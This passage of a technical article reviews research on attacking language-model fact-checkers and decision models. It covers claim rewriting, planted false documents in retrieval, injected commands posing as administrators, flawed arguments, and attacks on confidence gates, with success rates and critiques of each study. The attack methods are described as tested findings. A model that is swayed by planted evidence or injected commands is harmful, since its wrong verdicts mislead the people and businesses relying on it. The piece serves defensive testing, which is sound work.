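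An attacker who can publish web pages can instead leave the claim unchanged and plant false evidence where the search will find it. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), most fact-checking research assumes that nobody has tampered with the documents, and measures only how well a system finds evidence and how often its verdicts are right.

### An attack that rewrites the whole claim

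Bethany and colleagues automated the rewriting with two agents, both running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each round, the first agent rewrites the claim. Software checks that the rewrite is readable and keeps the original meaning, and the fact-checker answers "true" or "false". The attack succeeds if the rewrite passes the checks and gets the wrong verdict. Otherwise, the second agent reads the record of failed attempts and revises the first agent's instructions. The attack runs for at most ten rounds. In the paper's worked example, the first rewrite changed the meaning too much, the second kept the meaning but got the right verdict, and the third succeeded.

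The researchers ran this attack on 500 political claims from LIAR-New, after excluding statements that the dataset marks as impossible to verify. The table below shows how often it succeeded against four fact-checking systems. The "best older method" is whichever of four word- and character-swapping attacks succeeded most often against that system. "Rewriter alone" is the same attack without the second agent.

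| Fact-checker | Search and judging model | Clean accuracy | Best older method | Rewriter alone | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Live web search, Sonar | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL | Google's search service, Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | Google's search service, GPT-4o-mini | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | Keyword matching in an older system | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

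The figures for both agents have sampling margins of up to 4.3 percentage points and come from a single run. GPT-4o's output varies between runs, so a second run would give somewhat different rates.

The 97.02 percent figure for ClaimBuster overstates how often the attack got a false claim accepted, because Bethany and colleagues also counted "not enough information" as an error. They report that ClaimBuster often gave this answer to reworded claims because its keyword matching found nothing. The answer helps the attacker if the operator then leaves a false claim online without a label, but a claim sent to a human reviewer can still be caught.

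Most of the attack's success comes from the rewriter. On the three modern systems, the rewriter alone achieved between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the full attack's success rate. The second agent helped most against ICL, where it raised the success rate by about 10 points.

Bethany and colleagues conclude from the rewriter-only version that whole-sentence rewriting, not access to the target, explains most of the lead over the older methods. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the rewriter alone could still submit up to ten versions to the target fact-checker and needed only one to succeed, while the older methods used their ten queries on a surrogate. A fairer comparison would count only the rewriter's first version, or submit ten different word-swapped versions to the target.

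They also say that running the rewriter alone tests a single model that reflects on its own failures, and they conclude that the attack needs two agents. But the rewriter's instructions never changed in this version, so it had no record of failures to reflect on. A single agent with such a record might do as well as two.

At the reported prices, the full attack on 500 claims cost $150 to $250 per fact-checker and took 45 to 90 seconds per claim. The paper estimates that stopping after five rounds would halve the cost and still find most of the claims that ten rounds would flip.

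### What successful rewrites have in common

Bethany and colleagues found four patterns in the successful rewrites. The rewrites hedged with words such as "reportedly" and rearranged the sentence structure. They were also longer, with the average claim growing from 103 characters to between 132 and 159, depending on the target. They were harder to read, going from about an eighth-grade level to a college level on a standard readability scale.

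The paper suggests that hedging, length and rearrangement mainly disrupt the search, while complexity makes the claim harder to compare with simply written evidence. It describes these links as correlational, based on the type of change and which systems failed most.

Another problem is that the analysis compares successful rewrites with the original claims. GPT-4o may write long, complicated sentences whether or not the rewrite succeeds. To find out which features help, a tester should compare successful and failed rewrites of similar claims. A more direct test, which Bethany and colleagues leave to future work, would restrict the rewriter to one pattern at a time. They found that simplifying the text before it entered the pipeline made the attack less successful, but the simplifier removed hedges as well as complexity, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

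### An attack rehearsed on another system

Ou and colleagues gave their attacking program a list of ten tactics in three families. The invented examples in this table show how the program might apply each family to the claim about the governor.

| Family | Tactics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the search | Rare synonyms, indirect names, irrelevant background, scattered keywords | The state's chief executive, who took office in January, pared pedagogical appropriations by a third |
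| Confusing the judging model | Irrelevant true statements, complex syntax, conditional phrasing, double negatives | It is not true that the governor did not cut school funding by a third |
| Adding steps to the reasoning | Descriptions that the reader must resolve, single facts split into several relations | The person who signs the state's budget cut by a third the amount it sets aside for schools |

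After each round, a planning agent decided whether to improve the current wording, try another tactic in the same family or switch to a different family. The attacker refined its claims against GPT-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that can search the web. The researchers then tested the finished claims on three other fact-checkers that search the web. They used 1,642 claims from the MOCHEG collection, about half of them true.

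| Fact-checker | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Best character-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 8.9% |

The collection is balanced, so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than that under attack.

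The surrogate was right on 90.5 percent of the original claims, and Ou and colleagues explain that it can often find published fact-checks containing the exact claim and its verdict. A rewrite could therefore succeed only because the search no longer finds the fact-check. The same could happen with LIAR-New, since PolitiFact has published a verdict on every claim in it.

A new rumour has no published fact-check, so these tests may not predict how a pipeline would handle one. Clean accuracy would probably be lower, and rewording might do less damage because there is no published answer for the search to miss. A tester can check this by rerunning both the original and the reworded claims with fact-checking sites blocked from the search. Recent claims that nobody had checked before the test would be better still, but someone would then have to establish the right answers.

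Ou and colleagues also compared the surrogate's explanations before and after each attack. They found that the explanations changed much more when the attack succeeded, and took this as evidence that effective attacks work by changing how the system uses evidence and reasons from it. But a system that changes its verdict from "false" to "true" has to give a different explanation, whatever caused the change, so the comparison can't show whether the search found the wrong documents or the model misread the right ones.

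In both studies, rewriting a whole claim did more damage than changing characters or words, even on systems that search the live web. Success rates on the six language-model systems ranged from 18.8 to 40.34 percent. Because the studies used different claims, targets and forms of feedback, this is fairly good evidence that the weakness isn't peculiar to one fact-checker. The results aren't fully independent, however, because both attackers used GPT-4o to write the claims and the same embedding model to check them. If those checks passed many rewrites that changed the correct answer, the success rates in both studies would be too high.

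### Does the design explain the difference?

Bethany and colleagues attribute the range in their results to how the fact-checkers search, how closely search and judgment work together, and how accurate the fact-checkers are on ordinary claims. If this is right, an owner could choose a safer design before running any attack, but there is little evidence for this explanation.

Verifact and ICL both use Google's search service, yet the attack succeeded about 10 points more often on Verifact, so the search service alone can't explain the gap. The paper says Perplexity resists the attack because it searches in real time, but the other two modern systems also search the web. The paper reports no measure of how closely search and judgment work together. Each system also uses a different judging model, which could account for any of the differences between them.

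Clean accuracy doesn't predict which modern systems are most robust to attack either, as the earlier comparison of Verifact with ICL showed. Ou and colleagues even found the reverse order among their three targets. DEFAME had the highest clean accuracy and failed most often, while LEMMA had the lowest and failed least often.

The argument about search rests mainly on ClaimBuster, whose keyword matching probably makes it easier to disrupt. That would be a good reason to avoid keyword matching, but it is little help in choosing between two systems that both use a modern search engine.

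A researcher can test the effect of design by building pipelines that differ in one component at a time. For example, two search tools and two judging models make four pipelines. If changing the search tool alters the attack's success rate with both models, while changing the model makes little difference, the search tool is probably what affects the success rate. The researcher should run a new attack against each pipeline, because rewrites developed for one may miss the weaknesses of another.

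### Finding the stage that failed

A pipeline's owner needs to know which stage to repair. Giving the judging model documents known to be good, as in the stage test described earlier, shows whether it could have reached the right verdict. The search tool and the judging model both receive the claim, so the owner can also send each a different wording to see which stage the change affects.

Suppose a pipeline gets 200 claims right and an attack then flips 80 of them. The tester runs all 200 attacked claims again in each combination:

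| Version sent to the search | Version sent to the judging model | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 |
| Rewritten | Original | 24 |
| Original | Rewritten | 50 |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 80 |

If the owner could make the search ignore the rewording completely, 50 errors would remain. Doing the same for the judging model would leave only 24, so the judging model is the better place to start. In this invented example, at least six of the 80 failures (80 − 24 − 50) happened only when both stages received the rewrite. The most there could be is 30 (80 − 50), provided that every claim that fails with one stage disrupted also fails with both. These bounds help to check the assertion by Bethany and colleagues, questioned earlier, that an attack must disrupt search and judgment together.

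The tester should reuse the documents logged for each search instead of searching again. Each combination also needs several runs, since some verdicts will vary by chance. An outsider can't run this test on a commercial service whose only input is a text box, which is one reason for buyers to ask for access to individual stages.

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the search worked. Liu and colleagues describe two attacks that made fact-checking systems miss the evidence but still give the right label. The systems scored zero on a measure that requires both the right label and the right evidence, but they would have passed a test that checked only labels. To see how often this happens, the tester can run the judging model with no documents. If it still gets 70 percent of the claims right, much of the pipeline's accuracy comes from the model's memory or from a lucky default answer, neither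 of which will help much with claims about new events.

Names need their own tests because a search often depends on them. Liu and colleagues list attacks that replace a name with an uncommon alias, make it ambiguous or reduce it to a general term, such as "university" for "Harvard University". All three make the search less precise. Substituting a general term usually changes the claim as well, so it is useful for stressing the search tool but poor for estimating the attack success rate. An alias that refers to exactly one person or organisation avoids that problem.

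### What someone needs in order to plant evidence

To plant evidence on the open web, an attacker has to publish a page and get it ranked highly enough in search results for the pipeline to read it. A company's internal collection may be harder to add documents to, but a planted document there competes with fewer others. Planting evidence is easiest when the pipeline looks up a source the attacker already controls, as when a hiring tool visits an applicant's website.

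Most experiments skip publishing and ranking, and put the false document straight into the collection that the pipeline searches. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to write false documents and adds the target question or claim to each one so that the search is more likely to retrieve that document. Bethany and colleagues cite a 90 percent success rate for the attack with five documents planted in a knowledge database.

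That number is a poor estimate of the risk to a fact-checker. If a pipeline reads only five documents, five planted ones can displace all the genuine evidence. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies assumed planted documents would dominate in this way, whereas a fact-checker usually finds credible sources too. They therefore planted one to five passages per claim and left the genuine ones in place.

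The attacker first searches the web for passages that contradict the desired verdict. It then writes a false passage and tests it alongside those genuine passages on a stand-in fact-checker, revising it until the stand-in gives the desired verdict or the attempts run out. It puts likely search queries at the beginning of the passage to help the real search tool find it. The attacker needs no access to the target's search tool or judging model, only a way to add a passage to the collection.

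In one test, Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, judged each claim using ten passages. The ranges below cover four collections of claims about general knowledge, health, science and climate.

| Attack | Success with one planted passage | Success with five |
|---|---|---|
| Injected command | 31–50% | 14–36% |
| PoisonedRAG | 37–58% | 45–65% |
| Wu and colleagues' attack | 43–58% | 73–85% |

With five passages, PoisonedRAG succeeded much less often here than the 90 percent originally reported, though the tasks and models also differed. Injected commands became less effective on three of the four collections as the number of copies rose, perhaps because repetition made them look suspicious. Wu and colleagues report that when genuine counter-evidence was present, their own attack succeeded 67 percent of the time on reasoning models and 65 percent on commercial systems. They counted only full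 reversals between "supported" and "refuted", so these rates exclude cases in which the verdict only became uncertain.

A single planted passage reversed a large share of verdicts, even though planted passages made up less than one in a million of the collection. A large collection therefore offers little protection by itself. A search tool may return only ten passages, and the attacker writes the planted passage to match the query so that it ranks among them.

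### Fact-checkers that ask several questions

Some fact-checking systems break a claim into smaller questions and search for each one. This should make planting false evidence harder, because a document about the whole claim may not match any of the smaller searches. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted document might quote friends who confirm the letter. But if the system also searches for who first published the story, it finds that the source was a satirical website.

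He et al. designed an attack that copies this method. The attacker submits the claim, reads the fact-checker's explanation and divides the claim into its own set of up to ten questions. For each question, it plans a false answer that contradicts the explanation and is consistent with the other false answers. It then writes documents for the questions, with more for those that mattered most to the original verdict, and starts each document with a query the fact-checker might use.

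The researchers tested it on three fact-checkers that used GPT-4o-mini, with claims that each had originally judged correctly. DEFAME and InFact break claims into parts, while the third, simpler system searches for the whole claim. The claims came with an average of 823 saved documents each from a Google search, and the researchers added 1 percent as many planted documents, or about eight per claim.

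| Fact-checker | PoisonedRAG: planted share of documents retrieved | PoisonedRAG: verdicts reversed | Fact2Fiction: planted share of documents retrieved | Fact2Fiction: verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 69.1% | 42.4% | 68.1% | 43.4% |
| DEFAME | 65.6% | 33.5% | 64.8% | 42.4% |
| InFact | 24.7% | 35.8% | 25.4% | 46.0% |

Breaking the claim into parts protected somewhat against PoisonedRAG but hardly at all against the new attack, which was designed to target this method. When the planted documents equaled 8 percent of the collection, the new attack reversed 60 to 66 percent of verdicts on all three systems.

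The table also shows why a tester should measure retrieval separately from the verdict. On DEFAME, the two attacks got about the same share of planted documents into the search results, but the tailored documents reversed verdicts 9 percentage points more often, a difference that must come mainly from the documents' content. InFact retrieved a much smaller share of planted documents than DEFAME, yet its verdicts changed slightly more often, so a smaller share doesn't guarantee better decisions.

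The fact-checker's explanation helped the attacker most when the attacker could plant only a few documents. On InFact, spreading the documents evenly across the questions, instead of using the explanation to prioritize, reduced the attack's success rate from 46.0 to 33.6 percent at the 1 percent level. At the 8 percent level, the difference was 3 percentage points. Hiding explanations might therefore slow down an attacker who can plant only a few pages, but it would do little against one with a network of websites.

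He et al. also report a rate that counts every wrong answer, such as "not enough evidence" for a claim that is plainly false. On DEFAME this rate was 55.8 percent at the 1 percent level, compared with 42.4 percent for full reversals alone. An attacker who only wants to avoid a "false" label succeeds with either outcome, so a test report should give both rates.

The main reservation is that planted documents may be harder to retrieve on the open web than they were in the test. He et al. argue that planting is realistic because the documents in their benchmark came from 397,491 web sources, including platforms where anyone can post. But the planted documents had to beat only about 800 others in a comparison of embeddings. On the open web, they would also have to satisfy a search engine's ranking system, which may favour established sites. The reported rates are best read as the damage to expect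 once planted pages are among the candidate documents.

### Do newer models resist planted evidence?

Most of these tests used models from 2024. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested two later ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each of 638 claims came with three documents, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all three with planted ones. The claim and its correct answer stayed the same, and every system saw the same documents, so the test isolates the judging stage from differences in search.

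The planted documents were of four kinds. Some were persuasive inventions by a language model, and some followed PoisonedRAG. Others were copies of genuine articles with a key name, number, date or cause changed. The last kind contained an injected command that posed as an official document. This table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose the right label when it read the documents and answered in a single step:

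| Planted documents | Invented article | PoisonedRAG | Altered genuine article | Injected command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 50.2% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| 1 of 3 | 46.2% | 37.9% | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 26.3% | 29.9% | 33.2% | 7.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 4.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% | 1.9% |

The newer model still lost 11.5 points when one of three articles was altered and the other two were genuine. Across both models and all the methods tested, altered genuine articles did the most damage on average. They keep the style and apparent source of real reporting, so a judging model that relies on such signals has little basis for rejecting them.

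The bottom row, where every document supports the wrong answer, is harder to interpret. A model that follows its evidence will be wrong, and an owner may have told it to rely only on that evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining correct answers came partly from what the models already knew. The row with one planted document is a better test of a pipeline's judgment, because the model still had enough genuine evidence to notice a conflict.

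Even the clean accuracy looks low because there were six possible labels and only an exact match counted, so calling a false claim "mostly false" was an error. The researchers therefore also gave partial credit for near misses. This made a difference for RAFTS, a method in which the model builds arguments for and against the claim before it decides. With GPT-5.4 and one altered article, its exact accuracy fell from 51.7 to 9.2 percent, but its partial-credit score fell only from 82.5 to 61.4, so many of its wrong answers must have been close to the right one. An owner whose pipeline has only two outcomes needs to know how many of those answers crossed the line between them, which neither score shows.

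Adding steps to the judgment protected against some attacks but not others. STEEL, a method that assesses the evidence in several stages, was 42.8 percent accurate on GPT-5.4 when all three documents contained an injected command, compared with 1.9 percent for the single-step method. But when all three were altered genuine articles, its accuracy was only 6.3 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for the single-step method. A pipeline that passes a test with injected commands can therefore still fail badly on false facts.

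Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once and handed the planted documents directly to the judging model. To estimate what this means for a whole pipeline, a tester has to know how often planted documents get that far. If *p*ⱼ is the chance that *j* of the three documents are planted and *a*ⱼ is the accuracy in that case, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \sum_{j=0}^{3} p_j\,a_j$$

Suppose the search returns no planted document for 60 percent of the claims, one for 30 percent, two for 8 percent and three for 2 percent. Based on its results for altered articles, GPT-5.4's accuracy would fall from 50.2 percent to about 45 percent. This estimate assumes that the model is no more likely to misjudge claims whose searches are easy to contaminate than other claims. That assumption probably fails for obscure claims, because there are few genuine pages to outrank the planted one and the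 model knows less about the subject.

### Running a planted-evidence test

The tester can start with a saved copy of the search results for perhaps 200 claims, half of them true, and add one, then three, then five planted documents. These should include both persuasive fabrications and altered copies of genuine articles. For each claim, the tester should record how many planted documents the search returned, whether the verdict reversed, and whether it became uncertain.

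The tester should also repeat the test with accurate but unhelpful documents of the same length and subject, because any added document can cause an error by pushing a genuine one out of the results, even if it contains nothing false. If the accurate documents change 5 percent of verdicts and the false ones change 30 percent, the false content probably accounts for about 25 of those 30 percentage points.

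Testing on a saved collection of documents doesn't measure whether a new page would appear in a live search engine's results, and publishing false pages could mislead real readers. A tester could instead publish harmless pages about an invented company and see whether the pipeline finds them. This overestimates an attacker's chances, since nobody else is writing about that company. Pages with accurate information on a contested subject would face more realistic competition.

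Someone who controls both a claim and a web page could combine the two attacks by putting the same rare phrase in both, so that a search for the claim returns the page. The rewording and planting experiments described here each tested only one of these attacks. If an outsider could control both the claim and a page, as a job applicant with a website can, the pipeline's owner should test the attacks together.

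## Testing the final decision, the confidence threshold and human review

A pipeline can retrieve the right documents and still return the wrong verdict, because the attacker's text also reaches the model that makes the decision. Many organisations try to contain such errors by automatically acting only on verdicts with a confidence score above a set threshold and sending the rest to a human reviewer. A test should follow attacked cases through both stages, since a wrong verdict does harm only if it gets past them.

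### How a verdict becomes an action

In the résumé example, the judging model writes the number 71 and software has to extract it from the answer. A typed decision model receives a case, a question and a fixed set of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The best-known one is TypeSafe's Jev, and Hu and colleagues report that open models of the same type followed within weeks. When Jev chooses an option or a level on a scale, it also returns a confidence between 0 and 1.

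Suppose an insurer lets Jev choose between paying a claim, refusing it and asking for more documents, and sets the confidence threshold at 0.8. If Jev chooses "pay" with a confidence of 0.91, the software pays the claim. At a confidence of 0.6, the software would send the claim to a clerk instead.

Two numbers describe how the gate performs. Coverage is the share of decisions that pass it, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong. Together they give the share of requests that end in a wrong automatic action:

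$$P(\text{wrong automatic action}) = \text{coverage}\times\text{selective risk}$$

The case for a confidence threshold depends on calibration. If a calibrated model makes 1,000 decisions, each with a stated 90 percent chance of being right, about 900 will be right. TypeSafe trained Jev to be calibrated. But calibration describes an average over ordinary inputs, and an attacker can search for inputs that resemble the 100 or so that the model gets wrong.

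### Twelve attacks on one model

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, JevAdvBench, has 862 questions in 71 scenarios, including support tickets and content moderation. The answer is yes or no for 334 of the questions, one of several options for 357, and a level on a scale for 171. Jev gets a yes-or-no question right if its probability falls on the correct side of one half, and an option question right if it gives the correct option the highest probability.

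When the answer is on a scale, Jev gives the average level, weighted by probability. If it gives levels 0 to 3 probabilities of 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent, its answer is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9. The answer counts as correct if it is within half a level of the reference answer, so 1.9 is correct when the reference is 2.

The twelve attack methods fall into four families. Linguistic attacks reword the text. Contextual attacks add material that favours a wrong answer without ordering the model to give it. Hijacking attacks inject a command. Structural attacks rearrange the options or evidence, or add to them.

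| Family | What the attacker does | Correct decisions flipped | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Alters characters inside words | 24.1% | 578 |
| Linguistic | Substitutes synonyms | 9.1% | 109 |
| Linguistic | Paraphrases one passage | 8.0% | 18 |
| Contextual | Adds irrelevant background | 67.4% | 24 |
| Contextual | Adds a third party's opinion | 57.5% | 24 |
| Contextual | Adds a flawed argument | 77.2% | 24 |
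| Hijacking | Commands the model to give a certain answer | 92.0% | 24 |
| Hijacking | Poses as an administrator | 86.1% | 24 |
| Hijacking | Puts a command in a wrong option's description | 21.1% | 20 |
| Structural | Reorders the options | 2.4% | 24 |
| Structural | Reorders the evidence | 72.0% | 107 |
| Structural | Adds options that are wrong in one detail | 8.3% | 8 |
| All | | 46.3% | 24 |

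The attacking program uses Jev's probabilities to improve its attempts. If *p*ₖ is the probability of option *k* and *y* is the correct option, the program tries to raise

$$\ell = \max_{k\neq y} p_k - p_y$$

For example, if Jev gives the correct option 70 percent and the highest-scoring wrong option 20 percent, ℓ is −0.5. An edit that changes these to 50 and 40 percent raises ℓ to −0.1. The decision is still right, but the increase gives the program a signal that the edit helps. Once ℓ is positive, the decision is wrong.

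For most methods, a language model proposes 24 edits per round. The program submits them all, keeps the best and shows the language model the results before the next round. It stops when the decision is wrong by a margin of 0.1 or the query budget runs out.

Hu and colleagues then sent each variant three more times and counted it as a success if at least two answers were wrong. When they sent the unaltered questions again, only 0.17 percent of the answers were wrong, so chance explains almost none of the flips.

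The overall rate of 46.3 percent is an average across very different attack methods, some of which only shuffle the options. An attacker who can try every method will do better. For 91.5 percent of the questions that Jev had answered correctly, at least one method flipped the decision.

A tester who tried only paraphrases and synonyms would have found Jev quite robust. In the fact-checking experiments, rewriting a whole claim flipped up to 40 percent of decisions on modern systems. The 8.0 percent for paraphrases in this test is compatible with that result, because the attacker reworded a single passage and there was no evidence search to disrupt.

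Flawed arguments did far more damage. In one example, a customer asked how many disposable virtual cards she could create per day, and Jev had to choose what a direct answer must contain. The correct option was the limit. The attacker added an argument that the answer must be the account balance because the number of cards depends on it. Jev then chose the balance with a confidence of at least 0.96.

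That argument contains no instruction, so a filter for injected commands has little to detect. When Hu and colleagues excluded the 17 arguments that contained typical command phrases, the rest still flipped 77.6 percent of decisions.

Two figures in the table are less certain than they look. Only 25 questions were suitable for reordering the evidence, and the 95 percent interval for that method runs from 33 to 100 percent. The supposedly irrelevant background was often relevant, and the review that checked whether the correct answer had stayed the same discarded 57 percent of those variants. If the review missed any that it should have discarded, the true rate for background is lower than 67.4 percent.

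### Why another study found 1.8 percent for injected commands

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which explicit injected instructions steered only 1.8 percent of Jev's decisions to the answer the attacker wanted. Hu and colleagues report 92.0 percent for a direct command.

Repeated attempts explain part of the gap. When Hu and colleagues used a single proposal instead of a search, hijacking attacks worked only about a quarter of the time. Their inserted texts were also more than bare instructions. They ran from 30 to 180 words and could combine commands with misleading claims and invented changes to the scoring rules. It is unclear whether this explains the rest of the gap. A vendor's statement that its model resists prompt injection therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the injected text and the number of tries.

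### Do the same texts work on other models?

Hu and colleagues tested the variants developed against Jev on eight open typed decision models, without further search. The variants flipped 34.0 to 51.7 percent of the decisions each model had originally made correctly. These figures probably understate the danger, since an attacker could also search against the open model itself.

Contextual attacks were more effective than injected commands on seven of the eight models, and the flawed argument was the most effective single method on five. Two models that choose options by comparing embeddings were less vulnerable to injected commands than the others, presumably because they don't follow instructions. But adding options that were wrong in one detail flipped 83.9 percent of decisions on one and 60.6 percent on the other, compared with 8.3 percent on Jev. An owner who replaces the judging model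 should therefore rerun every kind of attack, including those that the old model resisted.

Consistency on harmless rewordings was a poor predictor of resistance to the attacks. Open-Jev-9B had the best consistency score of these models on a separate benchmark, but the attacks flipped 45.5 percent of its correct decisions.

Jev's reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, doesn't seem to be the cause either. None of the eight open models had this training. Hu and colleagues also compared two versions of another small model that differed only in this kind of training, and the attacks worked equally well on both.

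### What gets past the gate

Hu and colleagues tested a confidence gate of 0.8 using only option and scale questions that Jev had answered correctly, with a confidence of at least 0.8, every time before the attack. They left out yes-or-no questions because Jev returns no separate confidence for them. When they sent the chosen questions again unaltered, 99.4 percent of the answers passed the gate and none were wrong.

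Under attack, coverage fell to 58.7 percent and selective risk rose to 23.5 percent. So 13.8 percent of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action (0.587 × 0.235), and 41.3 percent went to a person.

A service that handles 10,000 such requests in a day, 100 of them attacked, can expect about 14 wrong automatic actions and 41 extra reviews. The 14 errors might be fraudulent payments, but they lower the day's accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points, so a chart of average accuracy would hardly show them.

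The day looks worse if the attackers know which method to use. In this table, the last two columns follow from the first two.

| Attack | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong automatic actions | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Flawed argument | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27.2% | 66.7% |
| Third party's opinion | 37.2% | 41.0% | 15.3% | 62.8% |
| Command in a wrong option | 44.8% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 55.2% |
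| Paraphrase | 85.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 14.2% |
| All twelve methods | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% | 41.3% |

If all 100 attackers used a direct command, about 41 would get a wrong automatic action. Putting the command in a wrong option's description caused hardly any wrong actions but sent more than half the cases to a person. An attacker who could edit the option descriptions could use this to overload the reviewers. A tester who looked only at wrong decisions would have dismissed this attack as weak.

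The owner could raise the confidence threshold. At 0.99, Jev automated only 37.7 percent of attacked requests and still got 7.9 percent of those wrong. Per 100 attacked requests, wrong actions fell from 14 to about 3, while human reviews rose from 41 to 62.

The main drawback of a stricter gate is that it sends more honest requests to human review, and these figures don't measure that. They cover only questions that Jev answered confidently enough to pass the gate before the attack, so they leave out the ordinary requests that the gate would have referred anyway. Wang and colleagues tested a 0.8 gate that also referred yes-or-no answers with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. It sent 26 percent of Jev's correct decisions on unaltered inputs to a person. At that rate, 9,900 honest requests a day would produce almost 2,600 reviews. Their questions came from academic benchmarks and may be harder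 than an insurer's, so the owner should measure the referral rate on its own requests before choosing a threshold.

The same gate can also fail in different ways on different models. With Decider-4B, one of the open models, 33.3 percent of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. With Kev-4B, only 2.5 percent did, but about half the requests went to a person. An owner with few reviewers might prefer the first model if errors do little harm, so a test report should give coverage and selective risk separately.

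### Comments that argue without adding facts

An added argument may introduce a new fact, which can change the correct answer. Wang and colleagues designed their attack to prevent this. The attacker could add up to ten comments of at most 400 characters each, all labelled as external. A second language model rejected any comment that added a fact about the case, contradicted the record, changed the question, told the target model what to answer or claimed authority. This second model was not shown the correct answer or whether the comment had worked.

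The comments could reinterpret a fact already in the record, add a step of reasoning, suggest another reading of the criterion, or make a wrong answer look better supported. Suppose a policy covers food spoiled by a power cut of at least four hours, and the record says that the cut lasted three hours and fifty minutes. A comment that "four hours" is obviously meant as an approximate figure would add no fact, but it could lead the model to apply a looser rule.

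The researchers tried this on 216 questions from three public benchmarks, all of which Jev had answered correctly. The attack changed Jev's answer to a wrong one on 75 questions (34.7 percent). A third model found no violation in 65 of those cases (30.1 percent of all 216). Successful attacks took about 14 queries on average. Two graduate students then checked 30 random successes without knowing which method had produced them. Three drew an objection, each from just one of the students. When the researchers repeated each of the 75 successful requests five times, Jev answered 72 of them wrongly every time.

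An earlier attack, JevOut, which may add facts, served as a comparison. It changed 125 decisions, but the third model found new facts in 99 of those cases. Its success rate was 56.6 percent before the check and 10.9 percent after it.

The confirmed success rate depended heavily on the kind of question. It was 59.7 percent on questions that require a judgment about a long story, but 17.6 percent on yes-or-no questions about a passage and 15.5 percent on rating the sentiment of a film review. Wang and colleagues explain that a question rarely specifies how its criterion applies to every case, so a comment can suggest a convenient reading. New readings of the criterion accounted for 62 percent of the successes that needed only one comment.

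Reinterpreting a criterion could be seen as changing the question, so the researchers tested the attack without this tactic on a smaller set of questions. Successes fell from 20 to 15. That difference could be due to chance, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on this tactic.

The 0.8 gate stopped 48 of the 75 successful attacks when the researchers replayed them. When they reran the attack's search with the gate in place, its successes on about 60 questions fell only from 21 to 13. An owner who tests a gate only with old attack texts will therefore overestimate its protection. Wang and colleagues also propose a defence based on who wrote each piece of text.

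### Why emotional stories did so little

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found much greater stability. They gave eight language models nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, each with explicit rules. In one case, an applicant needs a credit score of 680 and has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse the loan. One version of this case added a moving account of the applicant's hardship, and another added a neutral passage of similar length on an unrelated subject.

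The emotional story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Decisions differed in only 2.9 percent of matched pairs, and the differences went in both directions. The models were still responding to their input, since they gave the correct new decision 82.2 percent of the time when the researchers changed a decisive fact, such as raising the credit score to 700.

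Removing the instruction to ignore the story made little difference. A harder version also removed the rules against personal narratives and placed the story among the facts of the case. The shift was +2.4 points, and its interval still included zero.

An emotional story gives a reason to favor another outcome, but it doesn't change the fact that 672 is below 680. An invalid argument supplies faulty reasoning for the wrong answer, for example by claiming that the lender should round scores to the nearest 20. A model that works through the case may adopt that reasoning, even if it would never approve a loan out of sympathy.

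The experiments also differed in other ways, so the content of the text may not explain the whole gap. Chun and Elkins wrote their stories in advance, while Hu and colleagues searched for the version that worked best. Numerical thresholds leave less to interpret than many of the questions in the other two studies. Chun and Elkins saw a possible effect in an ambiguous case that required a judgment about "substantial progress", where the approval rate rose by 8.2 points, though the interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9.

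They also ran a small pilot in which another model wrote stronger stories. The average shift was only +0.6 points, but 43.2 percent of the paired decisions differed, which is hard to reconcile with stable decisions. If about a third of cases end in approval, randomly pairing unrelated cases would produce about 45 percent disagreement, so the figure may reflect how the researchers matched the responses. Until someone resolves this, the pilot is weak evidence either way.

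Commands did change the models' decisions. A one-line instruction to approve regardless raised the approval rate from 33.8 to 84.8 percent across the eight models, although Claude Haiku 4.5's rate hardly changed. The researchers placed this line ahead of the model's own instructions, where an applicant normally can't write, so the result is an upper limit on what applicants could achieve, rather than an estimate of it.

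A fairer comparison would use the same cases and models for all three kinds of text. A tester could take 100 cases with numerical rules and 100 that need judgment, then add a neutral passage, an emotional story, a flawed argument or a command. If the texts were the same length and each kind got the same number of tries, any remaining difference would come from the content.

### When a general language model gives the score

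Many pipelines score or compare texts with a general language model, known as an LLM judge, instead of a typed decision model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks on LLM judges and 8 defences against such attacks. The researchers tried to make the judges overrate deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation and summarising.

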